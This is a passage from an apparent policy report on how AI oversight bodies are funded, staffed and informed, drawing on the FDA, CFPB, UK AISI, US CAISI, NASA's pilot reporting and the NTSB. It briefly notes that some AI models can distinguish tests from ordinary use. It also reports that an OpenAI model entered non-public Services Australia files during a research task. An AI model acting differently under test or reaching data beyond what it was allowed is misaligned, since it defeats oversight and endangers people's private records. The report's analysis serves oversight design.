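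*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, by Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn (*New England Journal of Medicine*, March 2008), examined whether this speed compromised safety. It compared new drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. For the drugs approved just before a deadline, the odds that the manufacturer later withdrew the drug for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high, and the odds that it later received a black-box warning, the strongest kind on an American label, were 4.4 times as high. Withdrawals are rare, so the first figure was very imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.3 to 27.8.

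FDA staff replied that the study contained errors and that they could not reproduce its result with the agency's own records. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that Carpenter acknowledged mistakes that July but said the FDA's records had errors too. In his revised figures, 15 percent of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline later had severe safety problems. That is about 13 drugs, so moving a few between groups could change the result noticeably.

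*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) returned to the question with more data, starting with the timing of 1,034 approvals since 1950. Under the six-month deadline, a priority drug still awaiting a decision was about eight times as likely to win approval in the sixth month as in the fourth. The approval rate then fell nearly twelvefold by the eighth month. There was no such peak before the fees. For standard drugs, the peak came in the twelfth month until Congress renewed the programme in 1997, when the deadline moved to ten months and the peak moved with it, a shift that is hard to explain without the deadline.

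The evidence on safety is weaker. Among 337 drugs approved between 1993 and 2007, the odds of a later withdrawal were 6.92 times as high for those approved just before the deadline, and the odds of a new black-box warning were 3.27 times as high. Carpenter and colleagues adjusted for the disease, the drug's novelty and the company's experience, but they could not observe how much doubt the reviewers had about each drug. Reviewers may leave the drugs they doubt most until last, and some of those might have caused safety problems even after a longer review.

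Faster approval also saves lives when the drug is good. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2005 that faster approvals under the Act had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, while drugs later withdrawn had caused the loss of no more than 56,000. On those figures the deadlines were worth having, but a reviewer with a specific unanswered question should be able to take another month without endangering the agency's income. An agency could also publish how often its late approvals go wrong, since a bad approval may take years to become as visible as a missed deadline.

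### Money from the central bank

Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) in 2010, after the banking crisis, to police loans, credit cards and other financial products. To protect it from yearly budget fights, Congress funded it through the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. The Federal Reserve must transfer the amount the bureau's director decides it reasonably needs, up to a cap. The cap for 2011 was 10 percent of the central bank's 2009 operating expenses, or $498 million. It rose to 12 percent, or $598 million, for 2013, then rose with labour costs to $823 million for 2025.

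A trade association of payday lenders argued that this broke the constitutional rule that public money may be spent only under an appropriation made by law. The Supreme Court rejected that argument by seven votes to two on 16 May 2024, according to SCOTUSblog's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. Community Financial Services Association of America, Limited*. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for the majority that an appropriation only has to identify a source of public money and the purpose of the spending, so it does not have to be yearly.

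The ruling left Congress free to change the amount. A budget law of 4 July 2025 reduced the 12 percent to 6.5 percent, which lowered that year's cap by 46 percent, to $446 million. The Senate can pass this type of budget law by a simple majority, while most bills in practice need 60 of 100 votes. Mogilnicki and Bartholomew (2025), in *What's Next For CFPB After 'Big Beautiful' Funding Cuts*, thought the cut would make little difference at first because the administration already planned to shrink the bureau.

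The greater danger came from inside the bureau. Russell Vought, who also ran the White House budget office, became acting director in February 2025 and spent the bureau's savings instead of requesting new money. In November the Justice Department gave him a legal reason to continue. The statute funds the bureau from the Federal Reserve's "combined earnings", which the department interpreted as profit after interest costs. The Federal Reserve was making a loss, so under this interpretation Vought had nothing to request. His predecessor had received transfers in years when the Federal Reserve made a loss.

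Judge Amy Berman Jackson rejected the theory on 30 December, calling it an "unsupported and transparent attempt to starve" the bureau (Fortune, 2025). Ten days later Vought requested $145 million while still disputing her reading (National Law Review, *In a Retreat, CFPB Submits $145 Million Funding Request Following Court Order*, 2026). Two more federal judges have since reached the same conclusion. The latest, in September 2026, also held that the director has a duty to request the money (National Law Review, *Third District Court Rejects OLC’s Interpretation of CFPB Funding Statute*). Vought has left the post, and in July a judge approved an agreement that pauses mass layoffs until the Senate confirms a permanent director (Berry, *CFPB job cuts frozen until a new director is confirmed*, 2026).

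A drafter could prevent much of this by making the transfer automatic each quarter unless the director certifies in writing that the bureau needs less, and by defining "earnings" as income before any costs. Neither change would stop a president from appointing a director who spends the money badly. There is also a reasonable argument against insulating a body this much, because financial rules involve political as well as technical choices, and voters have fewer ways to correct a body whose budget their representatives don't review.

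### A reserve with $57,000 in it

The Public Health Emergency Fund, created in 1983, lets the US health secretary spend money quickly after declaring an emergency, but Congress has seldom funded it. The fund held about $57,000 in 2016, when the Zika virus, which can cause severe brain damage in unborn children, was spreading through the Americas.

On 8 February President Obama announced that he would ask Congress for about $1.9 billion. He signed a law providing $1.1 billion on 29 September, 234 days later, almost as long as the hypothetical 240-day response. Part of the delay came from a dispute over whether the money could go to Planned Parenthood's partner clinics in Puerto Rico. Meanwhile, officials diverted $589 million from other work, most of it from the response to Ebola. By the end of July, mosquitoes in Miami were transmitting the virus.

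The Disaster Relief Fund, which pays for the federal response to storms, fires and floods, normally holds billions of dollars. Congress adds to it every year, partly because nearly every state expects to need it. When the fund runs low, the Federal Emergency Management Agency pays only for immediate needs such as rescue and shelter, and postpones money for longer-term rebuilding. The agency did this on 29 August 2023, the day before Hurricane Idalia hit Florida, and resumed normal spending in early October after Congress added $16 billion. This kept the emergency response going, but towns still repairing damage from earlier disasters had to wait for money.

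A modest reserve can still be useful if it has money in it. In 2018 Congress gave the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention a separate fund for outbreaks, and in late January 2020 the agency could draw up to $105 million from it. Congress passed its first emergency spending on COVID-19, $8.3 billion, more than a month later. But a reserve shortens response time only if the body lacks money, not legal authority.

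### Matching the money to the work

Fees suit work that companies want done promptly, such as reviewing an application. Public money should pay for work that companies might prefer the agency not do, including inspections, enforcement and monitoring after sale. The FDA's experience also suggests setting a minimum level of public funding, preferably measured in staff as well as dollars.

An AI regulator would have to be more careful with fees than the FDA because far fewer companies would pay them. If five developers each paid a fifth of the regulator's budget through application fees, one developer's decision to delay a model could leave the regulator unable to pay its staff. A levy based on each company's past spending on AI would be steadier, since a company would owe it whether or not it released anything. The CFPB's history shows why the law should send the proceeds to the regulator automatically.

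Yearly appropriation is reasonable for a body that mainly advises legislators, provided people outside the legislature also use its work and would complain if it closed. UK AISI and the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre both rely on government budgets of this general kind. A reserve should cover sudden costs, such as hiring outside laboratories for a month, and it should refill by formula at the start of each year, because legislators tend to lose interest once an emergency is over.

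A public body usually shows signs of underfunding well before it closes. One sign is that its managers request less money than the law allows while its reserves fall. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) had $217 million in unspent general funds in July 2025. That would have lasted about three and a half months at the level of funding it requested for 2024, and the bureau expected to run out early in 2026 even with reduced spending.

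Delays in routine work are another sign of underfunding. In 2002 the FDA's median approval time for priority drugs rose from 6 months to 19.1, and the agency said it had too few resources for its workload. It approved only 11 priority drugs that year, so a few difficult cases could have caused much of the increase, but a supervisor should still have asked whether the agency had enough resources.

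When an agency loses staff, its internal maintenance may suffer before anyone outside notices. FedScoop's *Understaffed CFPB’s security program has foundational ‘weaknesses,’ OIG says* reports that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has lost nearly 30 percent of its staff since September 2024. The inspector general found that the bureau had left one person to manage its data inventory, delayed a review of known security weaknesses and suspended some of its risk management in March 2025. The bureau's chief information officer replied that the report overlooked major improvements and that there had been no major security incident in the 2026 financial year. Even if he is right about the improvements, the bureau may struggle to work out which sensitive records it holds if the person managing the inventory resigns.

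## Recruiting people who can judge the technology

A public body with a secure budget can still fail to fill its posts. Most of the people who can tell whether an AI model is dangerous learned how by building AI models, and AI companies pay far more than a government does. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, made this point to Congress in July 2026, when Jay Obernolte asked him whether the government's AI testers had enough resources.

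### Pay, delay and shares

The standard pay scale for US civil servants, the General Schedule, stops at a little under $200,000 a year. Experienced researchers at the leading AI companies often earn several times that, including shares. At the extreme, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Many good people will accept less money for work they think matters, but they may do so for only a couple of years.

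Agencies that hire slowly lose some candidates who would have accepted the pay. In recent years US agencies have taken about 100 days on average to fill a job, against a target of 80. Some AI testing also requires secret information, such as how nuclear or biological weapons work, and in 2024 a top-secret clearance typically took around eight months. If an agency starts the clearance only when the new employee arrives, it needs about 11 months to fill a job and have the person ready for classified work. That is longer than the entire hypothetical 240-day response, so the body must already employ the people it will need in an emergency. It can shorten the wait by starting the clearance as soon as a candidate accepts, and it can give new employees unclassified work until the clearance comes through.

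Owning shares in AI companies also creates conflicts of interest. A US criminal statute bars officials from working on a matter that would affect their own or a spouse's finances. A researcher who leaves an AI company may have most of her savings in its stock, which can be hard to sell while the company is private. She can avoid working on her old employer's models, but with five leading developers, that might rule out a fifth of the work, probably the part she understands best. If ethics officials tell her to sell, US law makes this easier by letting her postpone the tax on her gain. A government could avoid these conflicts by refusing to hire anyone from the industry, but it would then have very few people who had trained a large model.

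### Why officials bother to learn

In *Slackers and Zealots* (2007), the political scientists Sean Gailmard and John Patty asked why an official on a fixed salary would make the effort to become an expert. In their mathematical model, officials are either zealots, who care what policy the government chooses, or slackers, who don't. Expertise is worth little to other employers, and the legislature can't pay for it directly, but it can give experts discretion to decide policy themselves. Only zealots value that discretion, so only they become experts, and only if they expect to keep the job long enough to use what they have learned.

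Suppose that learning to test a new type of model takes an official three units of effort, and that influencing decisions is worth one unit a year to her. She gains two units by learning if she expects to stay for five years, but loses one if she expects to stay for two. If nobody will act on her findings, she loses all three however long she stays. A higher salary doesn't change these results, because she receives it whether or not she learns anything.

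The drawback of this arrangement is that the legislature gets experts with strong opinions and the freedom to act on them. Gailmard and Patty conclude that a civil service can't be both expert and politically neutral if officials respond to these incentives. Real officials may also learn out of curiosity or professional pride, which the model leaves out.

It assumes that people need the promise of a long government career to acquire expertise, which fits AI poorly. People will learn to test models without that promise because companies will pay well for the skill. A government therefore has to worry more about skilled officials leaving than about officials never acquiring the skill. Giving officials discretion still matters, because influence over public decisions is one of the few things a government can offer that an AI company can't.

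### Paying more, borrowing people and hiring for a fixed term

The simplest remedy is a special pay scale. US bank regulators have long set their own salaries, and in 2016 Congress let the FDA pay some scientists up to $400,000 a year, the president's salary. Such scales can cause resentment when a specialist earns more than the head of the agency, and they can draw staff away from other public bodies that need them. They also use up a small budget quickly. Fifteen experts at $290,000 each would cost about $4.4 million a year before pensions and office space.

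A second remedy is *secondment*, in which one organisation lends an employee to another for a fixed time. Since 1970, US agencies have been able to borrow people from universities, state governments and some non-profits for two years, extendable to four. This is quick, and the expert keeps her old job. But the National Science Foundation's inspector general calculated that the 184 full-time scientists the foundation had on loan in 2012 cost about $6.7 million more than ordinary employees would have, or roughly $36,000 each.

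Experts on loan from companies expect to go back, so their loyalties may be divided. A House bill, the BRIDGE AI Act, would nevertheless start a pilot programme to bring specialists from companies, universities and national laboratories into the federal cybersecurity agency, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*. It would be safer to have people on loan from companies build tests than judge a competitor's model.

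Kratsios told Congress he wanted talented people to come for "tours of duty". The usual model is DARPA, which hires its roughly 100 programme managers for terms of about three to five years and prints the end date on their badges. They are already experts when they arrive, and each can direct large sums to research projects with little committee review, which makes up for their short tenure. The turnover also brings in new ideas and discourages managers from trying to build lasting power within the agency.

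The same turnover would do more harm to a testing team, which needs to compare this year's model with last year's and remember how a company answered earlier complaints. Short terms also leave posts empty. If each tester stays 36 months and a replacement takes 11 months to start classified work, each post is empty for 11 months out of 47, and a team with 30 posts would have an average of seven empty. But the agency knows each end date from the start, so it can begin recruiting a year early and have the two testers overlap.

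Outside contractors can start sooner, but the agency still needs employees who can judge their work. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), for example, lets aircraft manufacturers' engineers do much of its certification work. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, a 2019 international review found that an FAA office of about 45 people was overseeing some 1,500 Boeing employees who did this work. FAA staff had not fully understood the flight-control software involved in both crashes, partly because Boeing had not kept them informed as it made the software more powerful. Firms that test AI models often have a similar difficulty because the developers are also their customers. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) points out that developers can limit the firms' access and stop using them.

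### A British taskforce with £100 million

The British and American governments announced AI safety institutes in the same week of November 2023. The British one grew out of a taskforce that the government had announced that April with £100 million in initial funding. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became the taskforce's chair in June and reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. By his account, the department had only one full-time researcher on frontier models when he arrived. He hired outside groups, including the one that later became METR, so that testing could begin while he recruited. The team had more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024 and more than 100 technical staff in 2025.

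UK AISI advertised technical jobs at £65,000 to £145,000. In the best-paid posts, roughly half the pay was a special allowance on top of a normal civil service salary. The highest figure was about equal to the maximum on the American General Schedule, so higher pay probably doesn't explain why the British institute grew faster. But London's AI companies generally pay less than San Francisco's, which makes a British government salary easier to accept.

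The institute has no statutory power to demand a model, so its access depends on the companies. At the November 2023 summit, leading developers supported testing before release, but Politico reported the following April that most of them had still not let the institute do it. Access improved that summer, when Anthropic let the institute test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that OpenAI's published safety documents for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable all list weaknesses that UK AISI found. The companies had a practical reason to cooperate, since skilled people would look for flaws in their models at the government's expense. A company that expected only bad publicity from the tests could still refuse.

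The institute is also well connected in government. Transformer reports that the institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, and that a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, became its interim director in September 2025. The institute kept its chair and continued to grow when Labour replaced the Conservatives in July 2024. In February 2025 the new government renamed it the AI Security Institute and dropped bias and free speech from its work to concentrate on crime and national security. This changed its purpose significantly, but its main testing work continued.

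### An American institute with borrowed staff

The Commerce Department put the US AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurement methods and technical standards. At first, the institute had no appropriation of its own and relied on staff borrowed from NIST. Congress provided up to $10 million in March 2024, and FedScoop reports that the amount was the same in fiscal 2025 and 2026.

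The Associated Press puts this at about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, which would make that budget about $80 million. Transformer reports that UK AISI has almost six times the American funding, a smaller gap because it counts a loan from a federal technology fund that brings the US total to about $15 million this year. That would put the British budget at nearly $90 million, so the two comparisons roughly agree. Transformer also reports that UK AISI has more than three times as many staff.

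The American centre, CAISI, still borrows people. In a spring 2026 announcement, it described a group of experts from several agencies who give feedback on its tests and may take part in them. This gives a small office some access to weapons and intelligence experts whom the Commerce Department would struggle to hire. But the experts' own agencies can call them back, and would be most likely to do so in a crisis.

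CAISI's access to models rests on voluntary agreements, as in Britain. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some on unreleased models, and developers often supplied versions with weaker safeguards or none. Its technical staff include Paul Christiano, who used to lead work on model alignment at OpenAI. Transformer reports that the staff are widely regarded as among the best in Washington. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, Watney's employer.

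In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It told the centre to act as the industry's main contact in government, examine foreign models and oppose foreign regulation that it considered too burdensome for American companies. These instructions turned an institute for studying safety into one that also represents the industry's interests abroad. By November 2026 its name was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

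In April 2026 the centre hired Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, as director. The White House removed him after four days. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites the Washington Post's explanation that officials had only then realised he had worked for Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. An official who has just left an AI company can have a real conflict of interest, but the usual remedy is to make him sell his shares and stay away from his former employer's models. His removal also gave other researchers reason to think they could lose a government job because of where they had worked.

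His successor, Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's science office, resigned in July after three months. The administration gave no reason, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. The director of NIST has run the centre since, in addition to his own job.

The centre also published assessments of Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, until the administration stopped such reports in June. Congress began asking for an explanation in August. A body that tests dangerous models will always have to keep some findings secret, since details of a weakness could help an attacker. But withholding all assessments makes it impossible for outsiders to judge whether the centre does good work. It probably also makes recruitment harder, because researchers build their reputations by publishing.

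In November two unnamed former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear the White House could soften the centre's findings to please the industry. Others think closer contact could bring the centre more attention and money. The British taskforce also reported to the head of government, so closeness isn't necessarily harmful. But Hogarth's reporting line was public, so anyone who suspected interference knew whom to ask. An informal line makes it harder to find out who changed a report or why.

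So far the centre's expertise has had little effect on decisions. Transformer reports that the centre seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the government's June order led the company to withdraw it, and that Fall had reportedly been briefed on what the model could do. But the outcome appears to have depended mainly on a struggle between advisers close to the president. In July the White House left the centre out of Gold Eagle, a new programme for coordinating reports of software flaws, according to NDTV. Gailmard and Patty's model predicts that experts with so little influence will stop investing in the job or leave it. The Associated Press reports departures, but some of the best staff had stayed at least until the summer, perhaps because they expected the centre's influence to grow.

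### Bills to make the centre permanent

The centre has appropriations but no *authorisation*, a law that sets out a body's tasks and permits Congress to fund them. Congress can fund a body without one, but the administration can then rename it, close it or change its purpose without asking legislators. Obernolte's AI Security and Innovation Act would authorise the centre. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the House science committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June. AIP's bill tracker, *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), listed no further action as of mid-November. Like the FRONTIER Act, the bill will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

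It would authorise $20 million a year, which hardly anyone involved seems to think is enough. The figure matches a ceiling set by House appropriators, according to Transformer. Obernolte proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew what the centre would need. Brian Babin, the committee's Republican chairman, suggested in *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup* that even the proposed increases might be too small, but he did not want to endanger the bill's progress.

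The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), the version the committee took up, would let the centre hire up to 15 experts at salaries as high as the vice president's official rate, a little under $300,000. Obernolte also proposed removing the limit of 15, but withdrew that amendment too. The substitute would replace the informal reporting line with a legal one, allowing the director to send findings straight to the National Security Council and giving the director a place in White House discussions on AI policy.

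The bill would do less about the centre's other recent troubles. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint the director, but the bill would not protect the director from dismissal, so a future administration could repeat what happened to Burns. Publication would be optional. The centre could not release information from a company without the company's consent, and no federal or state body could use that information to regulate the company. These limits would encourage companies to cooperate, as confidentiality did for CERT, but a regulator who learned of a danger from the centre would have to establish it again from another source. The centre would have no regulatory powers, and the section that creates it would expire after five years.

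Obernolte and Lori Trahan had earlier drafted a larger bill, the Great American AI Act. According to Cybersecurity Dive, it would have given the centre $300 million over three years and let it pay experts above the usual government limits. The centre would also have collected fees for licensing private verifiers, and its authority would have ended after three years, according to ArcaMax. By the summer, Democratic objections to the draft's limits on state AI laws had almost ended the bill's chances in this Congress, and the two sponsors were trying to pass parts of it separately. According to Crowell & Moring, Senator Mark Warner has since proposed having NIST lead the testing of AI models. This would add to the centre's work if the centre were given the job.

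Even if one of these bills passed, Congress would still have to appropriate the money. SpacePolicyOnline's *House Appropriations Subcommittee Clears NASA Bill on Party-Line Vote* reports that the House subcommittee's fiscal 2027 budget would cut funding for NIST, the centre's parent, over Democratic objections. Congress has not agreed a final 2027 budget. FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* says the Energy Department is operating at 2026 funding levels under a temporary law that expires on 11 December. If the same law covers the Commerce Department, the centre can't expect much more than its current $10 million until Congress acts.

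### When a testing team falls behind

We can't judge whether $20 million or $100 million is enough without estimating the workload. The yearly workload is the number of model releases multiplied by the evaluator-weeks each one needs, where an evaluator-week is one person's work for one week. If each evaluator works 44 weeks a year and spends 60 percent of that time testing releases, with the rest going to new tests, training and briefings, each supplies 26.4 evaluator-weeks a year. The table shows how many evaluators a team would need under different assumptions, all of them invented.

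| Releases a year | 10 evaluator-weeks each | 20 evaluator-weeks each | 40 evaluator-weeks each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5 | 10 | 19 |
| 24 | 10 | 19 | 37 |
| 36 | 14 | 28 | 55 |

A team of 20 can supply 528 evaluator-weeks a year. Evaluating 24 releases a year at 20 evaluator-weeks each takes 480, so the team can keep up with 48 to spare. Evaluating 30 releases would take 600, and the team would fall behind by 72 evaluator-weeks a year, or between three and four releases.

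Even with enough staff for the year, the team can fall short in a busy month. In 30 days it can supply about 51 evaluator-weeks, enough to finish two tests and about half of another. If three companies release models in the same month, one model will have to wait or go untested. The team could pause its other work to catch up, but if it does so often, its tests will become outdated.

Tests may also get longer as models learn to carry out longer tasks. Suppose the number of releases stays at 24, but the work per release grows steadily by 50 percent a year. The team of 20 falls behind after less than three months. Suppose its manager starts hiring then, and new staff take 11 months to arrive with their clearances. By the time they arrive, the team will need 29 people and will have a backlog of about 100 evaluator-weeks. To avoid the backlog, the manager would have to start hiring 11 months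 before the team had too much work, while it still appeared to have enough people.

Better software could reduce these numbers, since a program can run many tests overnight and AI systems can help read the results. But people still have to investigate surprising behaviour and decide whether the automated test measured the right thing. A testing body can easily check the assumptions by recording how many evaluator-weeks each release takes, and it can update the calculation every few months.

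If each evaluator costs $300,000 a year including pension, equipment and office space, a team of 20 costs $6 million and a team of 29 costs $8.7 million. The larger team would leave only $1.3 million of the American centre's $10 million appropriation for managers, secure buildings and computing power.

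## Learning of a danger in time

A testing team sees only the models that developers send it. To learn of most other problems, a public body depends on people who were present when they happened, and those people may have good reasons to keep quiet.

| Source | What it catches | What it misses | Why it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory incident reports | Serious events that a company has noticed | Events that the company overlooked or the law left out | Companies fear fines and lawsuits, or decide that an event doesn't count |
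| Protected voluntary reports | Honest mistakes and near misses | Deliberate wrongdoing, and how common a problem is | People doubt the promise of protection |
| The body's own tests | Dangerous abilities and faults before release | Products nobody submits, and behaviour that differs outside the test | Developers limit access |
| Whistleblowers | Things a company is hiding | Things its employees don't know | Employees fear for their jobs, shares and careers |
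| Accident investigators | Causes, including the regulator's own mistakes | Dangers that have not yet caused an accident | Witnesses fear blame |

A company can keep quiet without intending to deceive anyone. Boeing waited more than a year to tell the regulator that a cockpit alert did not work on most 737 MAX aircraft, because it had judged that the fault did not affect safety.

### Why pilots report to NASA

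On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood when they could descend. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United had a confidential reporting scheme and warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's.

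The FAA opened a national reporting scheme in 1975. Many pilots and air traffic controllers did not want to confess mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences, so the FAA paid NASA, which had no power over them, to collect the reports instead. The Aviation Safety Reporting System began work in April 1976, about 16 months after the crash.

A pilot who makes a mistake sends NASA a form with her name on a detachable strip. NASA stamps the strip with the date and returns it to her as proof that she reported. Analysts with aviation experience read the report and may call her with questions. If the hazard looks urgent, they alert the FAA or whoever else can fix it, without naming her. They then remove anything that could identify her and add the report to a public database.

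When someone reports an aviation mistake to NASA, the FAA is not allowed to use the report to punish them. If the FAA learns of the mistake in another way, it can still record a violation, but it waives the fine or suspension if the person reported the mistake within ten days and has had no violation in the previous five years. The mistake must also have been unintentional and must not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names attached.

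This gives a pilot who strays from her assigned altitude a selfish reason to report it, even if she thinks nobody noticed, because radar may have recorded the error. A pilot who flew drunk gains nothing by reporting. The system now receives around 100,000 reports a year, and NASA says it has never revealed a reporter's identity.

Because people choose whether to report, the number of reports can't show how common a hazard is. Someone also has to act on the reports. In January 2025 an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Investigators then found that the FAA already had data showing 15,214 occasions since October 2021 when an aeroplane and a helicopter near the airport had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other.

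Keeping reports anonymous would be harder in a similar scheme for AI. NASA can conceal the identity of one pilot among hundreds of thousands, but readers could probably guess which of five developers had lost control of an agent. An AI scheme would therefore have to rely more on limiting what the authorities may do with a report.

### An investigator that cannot regulate

The National Transportation Safety Board investigated the Washington collision. Congress placed the board inside the Department of Transportation in 1967 and made it fully independent in 1975. The department includes the FAA, whose own decisions may have contributed to a crash because it writes aviation rules, approves aircraft and runs air traffic control.

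The board can demand records and question witnesses. It publishes what it thinks caused an accident and recommends changes, but it cannot fine an airline, ground an aircraft or write a safety rule. It therefore has no rules of its own to defend and can criticise the FAA freely. Manufacturers and airlines lend it engineers, and the law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages, which makes cooperation less risky for them. The board can also recommend what it thinks safety requires and leave the regulator to weigh the cost.

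The National Transportation Safety Board made an urgent recommendation 41 days after the Washington collision, asking the FAA to close part of a helicopter route whenever aeroplanes were using certain runways. The government agreed within days.

The US National Transportation Safety Board reports that recipients have adopted somewhat more than 80 percent of its more than 15,000 recommendations. That figure includes cases where the recipient did something else that the board found acceptable, and it doesn't measure how long adoption took. In 1970 the board recommended automatic controls to stop trains whose drivers miss a signal. Congress required them on many lines only in 2008, after a collision in Los Angeles killed 25 people, and the railways finished installing them in December 2020. The board can't force a regulator to act, but the Secretary of Transportation must answer each recommendation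 within 90 days and give reasons for any refusal, which can embarrass the regulator.

The United States tried something similar for computing in 2022, when the Department of Homeland Security set up the Cyber Safety Review Board. In 2024 the board published a harsh report on Microsoft's security failures. In January 2025 the department dismissed all the board's members while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone networks. The board had no power to demand documents, and because it had no statute of its own, the department could end its work with a memorandum.

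### Four years without a definition

An American airline must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board of any accident and of certain listed events, such as a fire in flight or a failure of the flight controls. Airline staff can usually tell whether one of these has happened. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 left the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to define which cyber incidents must be reported, and CISA has still not settled the definition.

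The Act followed a ransomware attack that shut down a major American fuel pipeline in 2021. It will require organisations in 16 sectors, including hospitals and power companies, to report a serious cyber incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours. These requirements do not take effect until CISA issues a final rule. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) explains that under the proposed rule, organisations would have to report an incident only if it is "substantial", based on factors such as how much information they lost or how badly it disrupted their work. A hospital whose booking system has been down for two hours would have to decide whether the incident was substantial while its staff were still trying to restart the system.

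According to Federal News Network's *CISA revives push toward long-awaited cyber incident reporting rules* (2026), critics call the definition ambiguous and object that the draft covers an estimated 300,000 organisations, many of which already report to other regulators. Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House homeland security committee, welcomed the delay. He had wanted one report to replace the others, "not just another one".

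CISA published the draft in April 2024 and missed the legal deadline of October 2025. It then set a target of May 2026 and planned public meetings for the spring. A gap in the department's funding pushed the meetings back to June, according to Hunton's *CISA Plans to Finalize Cyber Incident Reporting Regulations in September 2026* (2026). CISA also missed a September target, and sent its final rule to the White House for review on 1 October. MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026) reports that the review was still under way on 11 November. National Law Review expects the rule to take effect in early 2027, nearly five years after Congress passed the Act.

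AI laws could repeat the problem. OpenAI's proposed federal framework uses the term "critical safety incident", which reminded Khan of the 2022 Act. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, does define the term, but narrowly. Developers must report an incident within 15 days if, for example, loss of control over a model injures or kills someone, or a model deceives its developer in a way that materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. An agent that breaks into a stranger's computer but injures nobody may fall outside the definition.

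A legislature could avoid most of this by listing a few events that an engineer can recognise, such as an AI agent running commands on someone else's computer without permission, and letting the regulator add to the list. The first list would miss some dangers, but companies could start reporting the listed events at once.

### Tests and tips from inside

Tests can reveal a danger before anyone reports it, but a product may behave differently when nobody is testing it. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed American emissions tests for years because their software recognised the test and turned up the pollution controls. Researchers at West Virginia University measured the exhaust on ordinary roads and found that one model emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Some AI models can also distinguish tests from ordinary use. A testing body therefore needs records of what models do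 in ordinary use and in the developer's own experiments.

Employees may already know what is in those records. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise it, under threat of losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI said it had never taken anyone's shares, and dropped the condition. The next month, 13 current and former employees of AI companies wrote in a public letter that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, but that many of the risks that worried them involved conduct that was not yet illegal.

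SB 53 protects employees who report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, even if nobody has broken a law, and makes large developers provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. But it protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage such risks, so an engineer who discovers a danger by chance may not be covered. OpenAI's framework would also protect whistleblowers, but that protection depends on the term "severe risk", which the framework does not define.

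An agency that invites tips also needs staff to read them. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants a share of large fines, received nearly 25,000 tips in its 2024 financial year, more than 14,000 of them from two people.

### Eighty-four days to an inbox

In June 2026 an experimental OpenAI model researching public spending on medicines found a way into non-public files on a statistics portal run by Services Australia. The agency administers Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI says it has found no sign that the model reached anyone's medical records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct most of what followed.

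| 2026 | Event | Days after the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | The model enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach by this date | 55 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 84 |
| 11 September | Staff find the email | 85 |
| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the flaw and tells the national cyber agency | 89 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the Australian AI Safety Institute learn of it | 93 |
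| 22 September | Services Australia first asks OpenAI for details | 96 |

The government counted 84 days, but the true figure is 83, because it was already 19 June in Australia when the model got in.

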